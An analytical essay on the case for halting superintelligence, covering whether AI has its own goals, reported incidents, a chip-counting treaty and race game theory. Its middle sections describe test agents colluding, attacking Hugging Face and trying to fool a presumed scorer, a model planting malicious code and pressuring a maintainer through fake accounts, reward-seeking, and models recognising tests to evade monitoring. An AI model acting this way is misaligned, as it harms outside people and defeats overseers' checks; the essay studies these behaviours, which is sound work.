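Another reply is that a ban on superintelligence would let people keep using existing AI. One critic predicted that even if AI became no more intelligent after 2027, the economy would grow by well over 5 percent a year, because companies would continue to adapt AI to robots and other uses. In the example, growth of 5 percent instead of 3 would reduce the loss only from 85 to 75 percent. Barnett answered that many proposals would limit the supply of AI chips, which would also slow the training of robots. Nobody knows yet whether AI well below superintelligence can produce most of the growth.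 If it can, the reply is much stronger, because a ban limited to superintelligence would let developers keep improving that AI.

Barnett also questions whether AI's risks are unique. He grants that human extinction would be new, but argues that major technologies have always destroyed what people regarded as their world. To a tribe of hunter-gatherers, farming might have felt like the end of everything that mattered. For many tribes it was, because violence and displacement wiped out their cultures. Humanity carried on, and Barnett is glad that our ancestors took up farming despite these losses. He thinks people who equate the world with the human species are making the same mistake as the tribe.

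One critic objected that the first farmers expected to eat the bread themselves, and would probably not have planted anything if they had known farming would lead to their replacement. Another said that most hunter-gatherers never accepted a trade, because farmers outnumbered them and then killed or displaced them. Barnett replied that most of humanity isn't deciding whether to develop AI either. That is true, but it supports Yudkowsky and Soares, who object that a few people are gambling with everyone's lives.

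### How to tell a specific objection from a blanket one

These cases suggest three questions to ask anyone who wants a halt:

1. Would they accept other risky technologies?
2. Can they name what would change their mind?
3. Does their objection depend on AI having goals of its own?

Accepting solar panels is weak evidence that someone doesn't oppose technology, because even Glendinning accepted them. Yudkowsky and Soares give stronger evidence when they defend London's use of coal, a technology that has harmed people.

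The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition that would end once there was scientific agreement and public support. Given their argument, Yudkowsky and Soares would also have to reconsider if engineers found a way to align a superintelligence on the first try. By contrast, Glendinning would still oppose television if it were proven not to poison the environment, because she also believes that it controls people's minds and disrupts their communities.

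However, if someone demands proof that AI is safe but would reject any proof researchers could realistically produce, they want a permanent ban on AI, though they may still welcome every other technology. Opponents of a halt should also be able to say what would change their minds, as Amodei did when he promised to stop if safe AI looked impossible.

Many objections to AI are specific but have nothing to do with its goals. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking studied 16 concerns about AI, including armed drones and the possibility that AI itself might suffer. A drone that does exactly what its commander orders can still be used to massacre people. Nielsen similarly thinks a dictator or a doomsday cult could do enormous damage with a perfectly obedient superintelligence, so he considers the power a system confers more important than whether it has an operator.

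Of these writers, only Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case for a halt mainly on AI having its own goals, so the question about goals doesn't separate Nielsen from Glendinning. If researchers proved that AI would never have such goals, Yudkowsky and Soares would lose their main argument. Nielsen would still worry about what people might do with such a powerful tool, and Glendinning would still want to dismantle the computers.

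### What the public thinks of other technologies

Pollsters do not appear to have asked supporters of a halt directly about nuclear power, vaccines or other unrelated technologies. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) provides the closest evidence, from a survey of Americans. In one part of the 2023 survey, 62.9 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Even more supported bans on AI-enhanced humans (71.1 percent) and robot-human hybrids (72.3 percent).

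If the same people answered all these questions, some of them must have supported more than one ban:

62.9 + 71.1 − 100 = 34

At least 34 percent of them would then have supported bans on both smarter-than-human AI and AI-enhanced humans, which is more than half of those who wanted to ban smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky and Soares advocate enhancing human intelligence, so many people who agree with them about AI may well disagree with them about enhancement. But all of these technologies would change or surpass human beings, and someone could reject them all and still be happy with nuclear power.

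General attitudes do make some difference. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), another American survey, found that people who supported innovation tended to be less concerned about AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that people who trusted AI companies and AI technology were less inclined to support restrictions, while those who saw greater risks or trusted the government more were more willing to slow or ban AI. The link with trust in government doesn't fit the picture of supporters of a halt as neo-Luddites, since Glendinning objected to computers partly because they strengthen centralised power.

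Most Americans who support a pause seem to want AI development to continue under better conditions. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67 percent favoured a pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place, and 16 percent opposed it. In the Future of Life Institute (2025) poll, one majority supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe and another supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two add up to well over 100 percent, so many people must have supported both. But the pollsters supplied these conditions, and respondents might not have thought of them on their own.

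In nine polls, Buterin asked his Twitter followers whether they would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year lead or see AI delayed by ten years for everyone. Each poll named a different group, and a majority chose the delay every time. Nielsen cautions that Buterin's followers tend to like decentralised alternatives to state currencies, so they would naturally dislike a monopoly. They are also unlikely to oppose technology in general, yet most of them preferred the delay.

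## Whether today's AI systems have goals of their own

Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a halt begins with premise 1, that advanced AI will have goals of its own. Researchers can look for such goals in today's systems, and in 2026 they could study real incidents as well as experiments.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Kaplan describes the agents as carrying out an assigned task, while Amodei describes them as a devoted collective acting outside its task. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages to one another and their chains of thought. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives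 some support to each description.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to extract a secret code from a program by exploiting one particular security flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them, mostly ones with impossible tasks, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model that the investigators call "highly persistent", and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

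Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce any flag without using the required flaw. But they believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues. OpenAI used no such scorer, and an agent could have gotten full marks by handing in its flag.

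The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Resources that the agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
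| Helping other agents | 21 |

Kaplan is right that the agents had not dropped their tasks for an unrelated project. But the instructions allowed only one route to the flag, and the agents knew that the attack was outside it. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences, but such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Of about 1,300 agents whose records the investigators searched, between three and six considered alerting a human, and none tried. A large share of the agents never finished their tasks because something stopped them at the same moment on 12 July, probably before they could submit an answer.

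Amodei's description fits the agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. One still had a very large budget left when other agents urged it to end its run early. It agreed, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But "devoted" may be too strong, as that remark suggests. Many of the volunteers believed the scorer would fail them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own after deciding that it might fail its task as a result. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

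The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of that model had joined the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them. They also did not examine how training produced the behaviour, which is the most important thing to know when judging whose goals these were.

### Three explanations

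An agent might overstep its task in this way because it follows instructions too literally, seeks reward, or has a lasting aim. The office assistant example can illustrate all three.

Suppose a clerk tells an AI assistant to clear the day's complaints, and it closes them all without a reply because nobody told it to answer the customers. The assistant has followed its instructions too literally. Its goal comes from the clerk and disappears when the clerk asks for something else. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives some evidence for this explanation of misbehavior. In the tests, GPT-5 sometimes falsified measurements or broke explicit promises, and the goals that testers wrote into its standing instructions significantly influenced how deceptive it was.

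An assistant that seeks reward closes the complaints because it believes that whoever scores its work counts closed complaints. It would leave them open if it believed that doing so would earn a higher score, regardless of what the clerk had said.

An assistant with a lasting goal of closing requests still wants to close them when a clerk gives it a different task or when nobody is scoring its work. Yudkowsky and Soares fear this kind of goal.

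Reward-seeking and lasting aims both count as goals of a system's own, since nobody intended them. Literal obedience is a doubtful case, because the user did choose the end. The explanations predict different behaviour in new situations:

| New situation | Literal obedience | Reward-seeking | Lasting aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user assigns unrelated work | Pursues the new task | Pursues whatever it expects to score well | Works towards the old end when it can |
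| The user forbids the harmful step | Stops | Stops if it expects to lose marks | Stops if disobeying would put the aim at risk |
| The grader turns out to reward something else | Carries on as instructed | Changes its behaviour | Changes only as far as this protects the aim |

The behavior of the Hugging Face agents fits reward-seeking best. Their instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the flag by any other route, so agents that obeyed literally should have stopped. These agents spent days trying to satisfy a scorer they wrongly believed existed. Their sacrifices for one another fit less well, unless the agents that made them had nothing to lose or were applying what they had learned about teamwork.

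There is little sign that the agents had a lasting aim. An agent with one would have reason to hide from the people who could stop it, but the investigators found that the agents reasoned only rarely and weakly about escaping human notice, though they often reasoned about getting past automated checks. However, the investigators' assignment did not include checking whether the same models behave this way in other work, where a lasting aim would also appear.

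### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model whose goal is to please its grader and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of fictitious news articles, memos and textbooks, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then got the same work with the same instructions, so any difference in their behavior had to come from what they had learned about the grader and the leadership.

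The researchers did not state the grader's wishes in the instructions because a capable model might disbelieve the instructions or suspect a test. They contrasted the grader with another authority because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late stage of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, which trained capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise.

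| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
| Late | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

One can also compare the odds, meaning the chance that a model breaks its promise divided by the chance that it keeps it:

Early: (0.40 ÷ 0.60) ÷ (0.24 ÷ 0.76) ≈ 2

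Late: (0.87 ÷ 0.13) ÷ (0.09 ÷ 0.91) ≈ 68

Early in training, the model's odds of breaking a promise doubled when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. Later in training, the same belief multiplied the odds by about 68. The later model still kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed honesty would score well, so it had not simply become more dishonest.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in matters of no moral importance, such as whether a program should use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, versions of the model from later in training more often followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The model's choices between two of these other authorities changed comparatively little during training, which suggests that training made it more responsive to graders in particular.

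The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one authority, and it identified the correct authority each time. They also measured a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed wishes by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

Supporters of a halt can take this as evidence for premise 1. Nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that would lie to its supervisor to score well, and more training made the tendency stronger. People who regard control as ordinary engineering can answer that the researchers measured the problem before the company's safety training, when engineers would want to find it. Both readings are reasonable, but Højmark and colleagues give a reason to doubt that safety training will remove the problem. A model that correctly guesses what the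 safety graders want will also score well in safety training, so the training has nothing to correct.

The results cover only coding tasks and one older model, and the researchers acknowledge that something in the invented documents might have favoured one authority over another. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that pleases its grader so that nobody changes some other aim it has. The two look the same as long as there is a grader. If grading ended, the first would have nothing definite left to pursue, while the second would be free to pursue its other aim.

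### Reasoning about future models

A model can protect an aim in this way only if it understands that training may change that aim. There is some evidence that models understand this, since they sometimes consider how their current behaviour will affect later versions, and in some cases describe those versions as their future selves. A model that reasons this way might be protecting goals it believes its developers want, but the same reasoning could lead it to preserve bad goals.

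Such reasoning is closer to a lasting aim than anything in the Hugging Face records, because it concerns what later versions of the model will do. But goals that a model protects are not its own, in the sense used here, if its developers want it to have them. A system that guards its intended goals against accidental change might even be safer than one that doesn't. The danger arises when a model has misunderstood what its developers want. Developers correct such mistakes by further training, and a model that tries to keep that training from changing it makes them harder to correct.

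OpenAI reports that a model in the late stages of capabilities training may correctly recognise a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that it will score best by following every instruction, even a dangerous one. In some scenarios, its reasoning about tests and rewards became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training. Because such reasoning can be mistaken or hard to interpret, a few sentences about future models in a chain of thought are weak evidence of a settled aim. A test like the one Højmark and colleagues used on o3 would give stronger evidence, because it would show whether the model acts differently when it believes its conduct can no longer influence later versions.

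### Telling a model that its target is real

Later in July, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could solve a security puzzle on a simulated network. The model tried to get malicious code into a real, unrelated software project, and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. As far as the institute knows, nobody came to harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs.

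In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it might have made an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at the institute by replaying the incident. During a long task, software regularly condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information that stated or suggested that the maintainer and the internet connection were real. They let the model continue in a simulation where it could not reach any real person. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would do harm.

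After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would hurt a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16 additions, it still went ahead with the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, the rate fell to 3 runs out of 25.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 arguments that Mythos 5 and other models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, none of which supported the conclusion. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer must be an AI. But a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. All the bad arguments favoured continuing the attack, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable models did, so lack of ability can't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues think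 the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, but admit they have only indirect evidence.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. These conditions explain why nothing stopped the attack, but not why the model continued after reading that its target was a real person.

The replay is good evidence against an honest mistake, but it does not settle which of the three explanations is right. Literal obedience fits because an order not to attack changes the assigned task, while information about the maintainer does not. Reward-seeking fits equally well if the model took the order as a clue to what would score well. A lasting aim is also possible, though nothing in the replay points to one. The gap between the model's answers and its actions suggests a fault in training. Järviniemi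 and colleagues propose that alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. That would be goal misgeneralisation, as with the useless shields.

It also makes unintended behaviour harder to catch. Anthropic had a similar incident with Mythos 5 and concluded that its monitoring system would probably have missed the attack, because the model's written reasoning made it look legitimate.

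### Newer models and the suspicion of a test

The strongest evidence against a growing problem comes from Anthropic's later models. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security puzzles and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver harmful code to somebody outside the task:

| Model | Attempts to deliver an attack |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 percent |
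| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 percent |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 percent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 percent |

Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, almost never attacked. When it and the two newer Opus models did not attack, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. If making AI more capable inevitably produced unintended aims, as MIRI's argument suggests, these models should not have improved so much.

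However, the newer Claude models also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, though Mythos 5 wrote down this suspicion in only 2 percent of runs. A reward-seeking model that recognised the test would behave well in it, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether Anthropic improved the models' alignment or only their ability to recognise a test.

A simple calculation shows how much of the change suspicion could explain. Suppose a model attacks in 60 percent of runs when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of runs, the measured rate is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 percent, even though its character hasn't changed. To reach Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3 percent, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5 percent of runs, whether or not it wrote this down. Suspicion that frequent seems unlikely, so Anthropic probably made some real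 progress, but the table doesn't show how much.

OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction, with attack rates rising from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Moral objections explain little of GPT-5.5's score, since it mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because it stated in 89 percent of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it may have thought it wasn't attacking anyone real.

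Anthropic's models had not improved steadily before this either. UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. It found that Claude Mythos Preview did so about twice as often as the earlier Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to have the problem.

Serious incidents also seem to be rare. Anthropic searched a large collection of transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search picked out. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. In all four, the evaluators had incorrectly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. These cases support premise 1 less than the British case does, since Claude had good reason to believe its targets were not real. But Anthropic searched only for signs of internet access, so it would have missed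 a model that pursued an unintended aim in ordinary office work.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

So far, the evidence supports a limited version of premise 1. Some systems pursue aims that nobody intended, chiefly to score well or to finish a task regardless of the limits, and they do so persistently enough to attack strangers. Such an aim affects what a model does, whether or not the model can make it its own in the philosophical sense that Archer and Suhendra require. But no experiment described here has shown a model keeping the same aim across different kinds of work, as a plan to take control would require.

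Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could also measure other dispositions that models might hide in a test. It could be adapted to separate all three explanations if researchers changed two beliefs instead of one: what the grader rewards, and whether anyone will ever grade or retrain the model again. Imagine that they train copies of the office assistant in this way and give every copy the same instruction, to deal with the day's complaints. They then count how many unsolved complaints each copy closes. With invented numbers, the results might be:

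| If the assistant | Grader rewards closing | Grader rewards solving | Grading has ended for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions too literally | 30 percent | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| Seeks reward for its own sake | 90 percent | 10 percent | No clear prediction |
| Has a lasting aim of closing requests | 90 percent | 10 percent | 90 percent |

An assistant that obeys instructions literally would act the same whether or not it believed it was being graded. Reward-seeking and a lasting aim would produce the same results in every column except the last, where the assistant no longer needs to please anyone. Even there, a result of 90 percent might come from a habit left over from training. The researchers would therefore have to move the assistant to unrelated work, such as writing the firm's software, and see whether it still went out of its way to get requests closed.

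The hardest part would be making a capable model believe that grading has ended. Højmark and colleagues taught beliefs to models, but the models did not always recall them. Some models also recognised their tests and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. Researchers would also need access to the right model. Wijk and colleagues could not question the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use it either.

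## Whether a halt would work, and what it would cost

Even proof that AI systems have goals of their own wouldn't justify a halt that governments couldn't enforce, or one that did more harm than it prevented. Premise 5 therefore combines two claims, that a halt can work and that it would do less harm than it prevents. The claims are connected, because a halt that breaks down after ten years still does the harm of a ten-year delay.

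### An agreement that counts chips

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting the computation used in training, which inspectors can measure. Computation is counted in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic.

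| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No permission needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| More than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 further operations on a model that already exists | Forbidden |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. The limit would therefore have forbidden a model people were already using. MIRI's researchers chose a low limit because they expect better algorithms to produce more capable models with the same computation.

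The agreement would also control chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need two years for 10^24.

Governments would ban research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Research into particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal, and some projects could get permission to exceed the training limit. Inspectors could interview AI researchers and track where they work. MIRI's researchers estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential.

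The United States and China would run the agreement together. If a country broke the rules, others would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage, seize or bomb its AI facilities, even if it had never signed. A country could leave with a year's notice, but would have to give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The agreement would have no end date, though the restrictions might end once alignment researchers had succeeded for several years and experts agreed that their methods worked, which could take decades.

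### Finding the chips

The argument that inspectors could enforce such an agreement rests on how few companies make AI chips. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90 percent of them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. Inspectors could track new chips from a few factories to the data centres that use them, although China is developing its own supply.

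Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. MIRI's researchers think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. By their figures, 1,000 hidden H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 operations in about 12 days. A run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster more than three years, so the low limit gives inspectors some margin for error.

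The same data-centre chips can run a chatbot or train its successor, so inspectors would have to determine which they were doing. Training currently requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so inspectors could require slow connections between chips. They could also measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If these methods failed, enforcing a halt would require keeping the chips switched off.

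The draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, because armies and intelligence agencies wouldn't accept the usual inspections. But those sites are where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

Better algorithms could eventually defeat the limits even if inspectors found every chip. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years:

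3^4.2 ≈ 100

A run of 10^22 operations, which needs no permission, could then produce what takes 10^24 today. They would therefore restrict research, though they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. A large secret project would probably attract attention, but a few people developing a new method on ordinary computers might not.

The draft's assessment of AI models is also out of date. In 2025, it said that existing models could do little to speed up AI research. It warned that if a model could automate much of that research, inspectors would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so models may soon reach that point. Letting people keep their existing AI reduces what they lose in a halt, but it makes the halt harder to enforce if that AI can help build a better one.

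Under the November draft, a country that suspected another of cheating could ask for an inspection at short notice. But the United States and China would both have to approve it, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, avoids this problem by letting a majority of a 15-member council decide. The two countries might be less willing to sign that version, since other members could outvote them. Under the November draft, the two countries would also rely on their own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, whom other countries would offer asylum.

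The closest precedent is the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after withdrawing. The world has survived these failures, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it wouldn't survive even one similar failure of a halt on AI.

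### The race as a game

The effort inspectors need depends on how much a country would gain by cheating. People who want their country to race usually describe a prisoner's dilemma like the one between humans and AIs in Salib and Goldstein's model, except that countries choose whether to race instead of whether to attack.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from this picture and change it in three steps. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best people at every mental task. The table shows one country's payoffs in each case, and the other country's payoffs mirror these.

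| What happens | As supporters of racing see it | Counting the dangers of a race | Doubting that the winner would dominate | Counting the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the other country races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

They first argue that a race makes several disasters more likely. AI might take over, a small group might use it to seize power, or a country might start a war to stop its rival from getting it first. AI might also make it possible to locate a rival's nuclear submarines, which could tempt someone to strike. Solving alignment would prevent only a takeover by AI. A race also gives researchers less time with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it.

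Next, they question the benefit of leading in AI. A small lead might not bring military dominance, and a large one would be hard to keep, since rivals could steal the leader's model weights or sabotage its data centres. If AI improved itself very quickly, the lead could grow, but so would the chance that the leading country lost control of its AI.

Finally, countries that cooperate can share safety research and reduce the risk of war. With these benefits, each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, but still prefers to race if it expects the other to race, so cooperation depends on whether they trust each other.

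Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as a ranking. Even so, the last step assumes much of what supporters of a halt need to prove. Cooperation is worth 5 only if countries can check that others are complying and punish those that aren't.

They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think that is never certain, and that racing could provoke the race a country fears. In 2025 they saw no real race to AGI yet, since governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. By late 2026 that view was harder to defend. Even Amodei's plan for pacing would deny China chips to keep it from catching up.

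Another option is deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence. This could gain time, but a government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous system was inside. The military measures in MIRI's draft carry the same risk.

### When pausing serves a country's own interest

The May 2026 paper *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates how bad a disaster would have to be before a selfish country would choose to pause. The paper isn't independent support for Dung's earlier argument, because he is one of its seven authors and two others work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

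In the model, two countries each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a country's chance of developing superintelligence first. But if a racing country wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a disaster that harms both countries equally. A pause is perfectly safe, and one of the two countries still eventually develops superintelligence.

If a safe win is worth 100 points and a safe loss is worth 0, the paper's formulas give the results below for two equally advanced countries that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible. For comparison, the first column of numbers adds the case of a weapon that never escapes its owner's control.

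| What happens | A weapon its owner controls | Disaster costs 100 points | Disaster costs 500 points | Disaster costs 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| This country races and its rival pauses | 82 | 57 | 8 | −53 |
| This country pauses and its rival races | 18 | 6 | −43 | −104 |
| Both race | 50 | 28 | −33 | −108 |

If a disaster means a loss of 100 points, each country does better to race whatever its rival does. At 500, it does better to match its rival, whether that means pausing or racing, as in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's last column. At 1,000, it does better to pause whatever its rival does. The best strategy changes at about 160 points and at about 890.

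The thresholds fall if winning has a smaller advantage over losing. If losing the race without a disaster were still worth 30 points, a country would join a mutual pause once the loss from a disaster reached about 80 points instead of 160. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also lowers the thresholds.

An unequal race is harder to stop. Suppose one country would win 88 percent of the time if both behaved alike, and a disaster counts as a loss of 200 points. The leader should pause even if its rival races, because it will probably win without taking the risk. The country behind should race, since cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. An agreement would have to reward the weaker country for pausing or penalize it for racing.

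The model is very simple, with only two countries that each choose once. It assumes that a pause carries no danger and that both countries know how bad a disaster would be, whereas real governments act on what they believe. The paper cites polls, expert warnings and new AI safety institutes as signs that concern is rising, but most of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the American government published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title.

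### Why it matters who controls the AI

The table also illustrates Miotti's argument for why agency matters to a halt. With a weapon that its owner controls, a country that races scores 82 points instead of 50 if its rival halts, and 50 instead of 18 if its rival races. A more powerful weapon only gives a country more reason to want it first. An agent that nobody controls threatens its owner too, and if the disaster is bad enough, the advantage of being first disappears.

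In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call AI development "a race to suicide" and argue that no government that understood this would want to win. They concede that a reckless leader might go ahead if he saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but they think the real odds are far worse. Judging by the model, though, even a 15 percent risk can be enough for countries to prefer a mutual pause if they regard the disaster as several times worse than losing the race.

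They do need to believe that the danger applies to their own AI. A president might accept that AI tends to acquire goals of its own and still trust the country's best laboratory to prevent it. That president would see superintelligence as a weapon the country could control, so the first column applies.

If researchers used a halt to learn how to control superintelligence, they would remove the main danger, which would also bring back the reason to race. MIRI's researchers partly foresee this and suggest that governments also deal with misuse and the concentration of power before lifting the restrictions.

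### A ban that might never end

In 2023, Matthew Barnett warned that a pause on AI might become permanent. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. The moratorium that biologists adopted in 1974 on certain DNA experiments ended quickly, but the three-month moratorium on nuclear power that Germany announced after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants.

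He expected people who feared for their jobs to defend the ban after its original purpose had passed. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe if it might be hiding its intentions. The belief that AI has its own goals can make a halt harder to end as well as easier to begin, because someone who expects deception will distrust a good test result.

MIRI's draft gives this worry some basis. The parties would review the agreement every three years, but either the United States or China could block any permanent loosening of the limits. MIRI's researchers want a long halt because they think five years might not be enough.

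Barnett also feared that enforcing a halt for decades would probably require a global police state, because more people could train dangerous AI as computers and algorithms improve. Any country that broke the ban might also become enormously rich. He compared this to tax havens, which survive because each one profits from refusing to go along with other countries. The growth lost to a halt would therefore give countries a reason to break it.

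One critic replied that people and governments would abandon the pause before accepting such a state. That makes tyranny less likely, but it also means the pause might not last.

MIRI's researchers accept that their proposed agreement would give governments powers they could abuse, but consider the present course more dangerous. They argue that if a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it and could rule unchallenged. This argument is awkward for MIRI, which thinks nobody is close to being able to align a superintelligence. It is more persuasive to people who are unsure whether AI will be controllable, since they have reason to fear both that humans will lose control of it and that a few people will use it to rule.

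### The people who would die waiting

Nick Bostrom's work on instrumental convergence underlies much of the case for a halt, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he argues that a long delay could be worse for people now alive than a considerable risk of disaster. He compares developing superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, rather than to playing Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will if it is left untreated. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

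His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. He gives the average person 40 more years without it. If it held everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. Building it would then increase life expectancy whenever

(1 − risk of disaster) × 1,400 > 40

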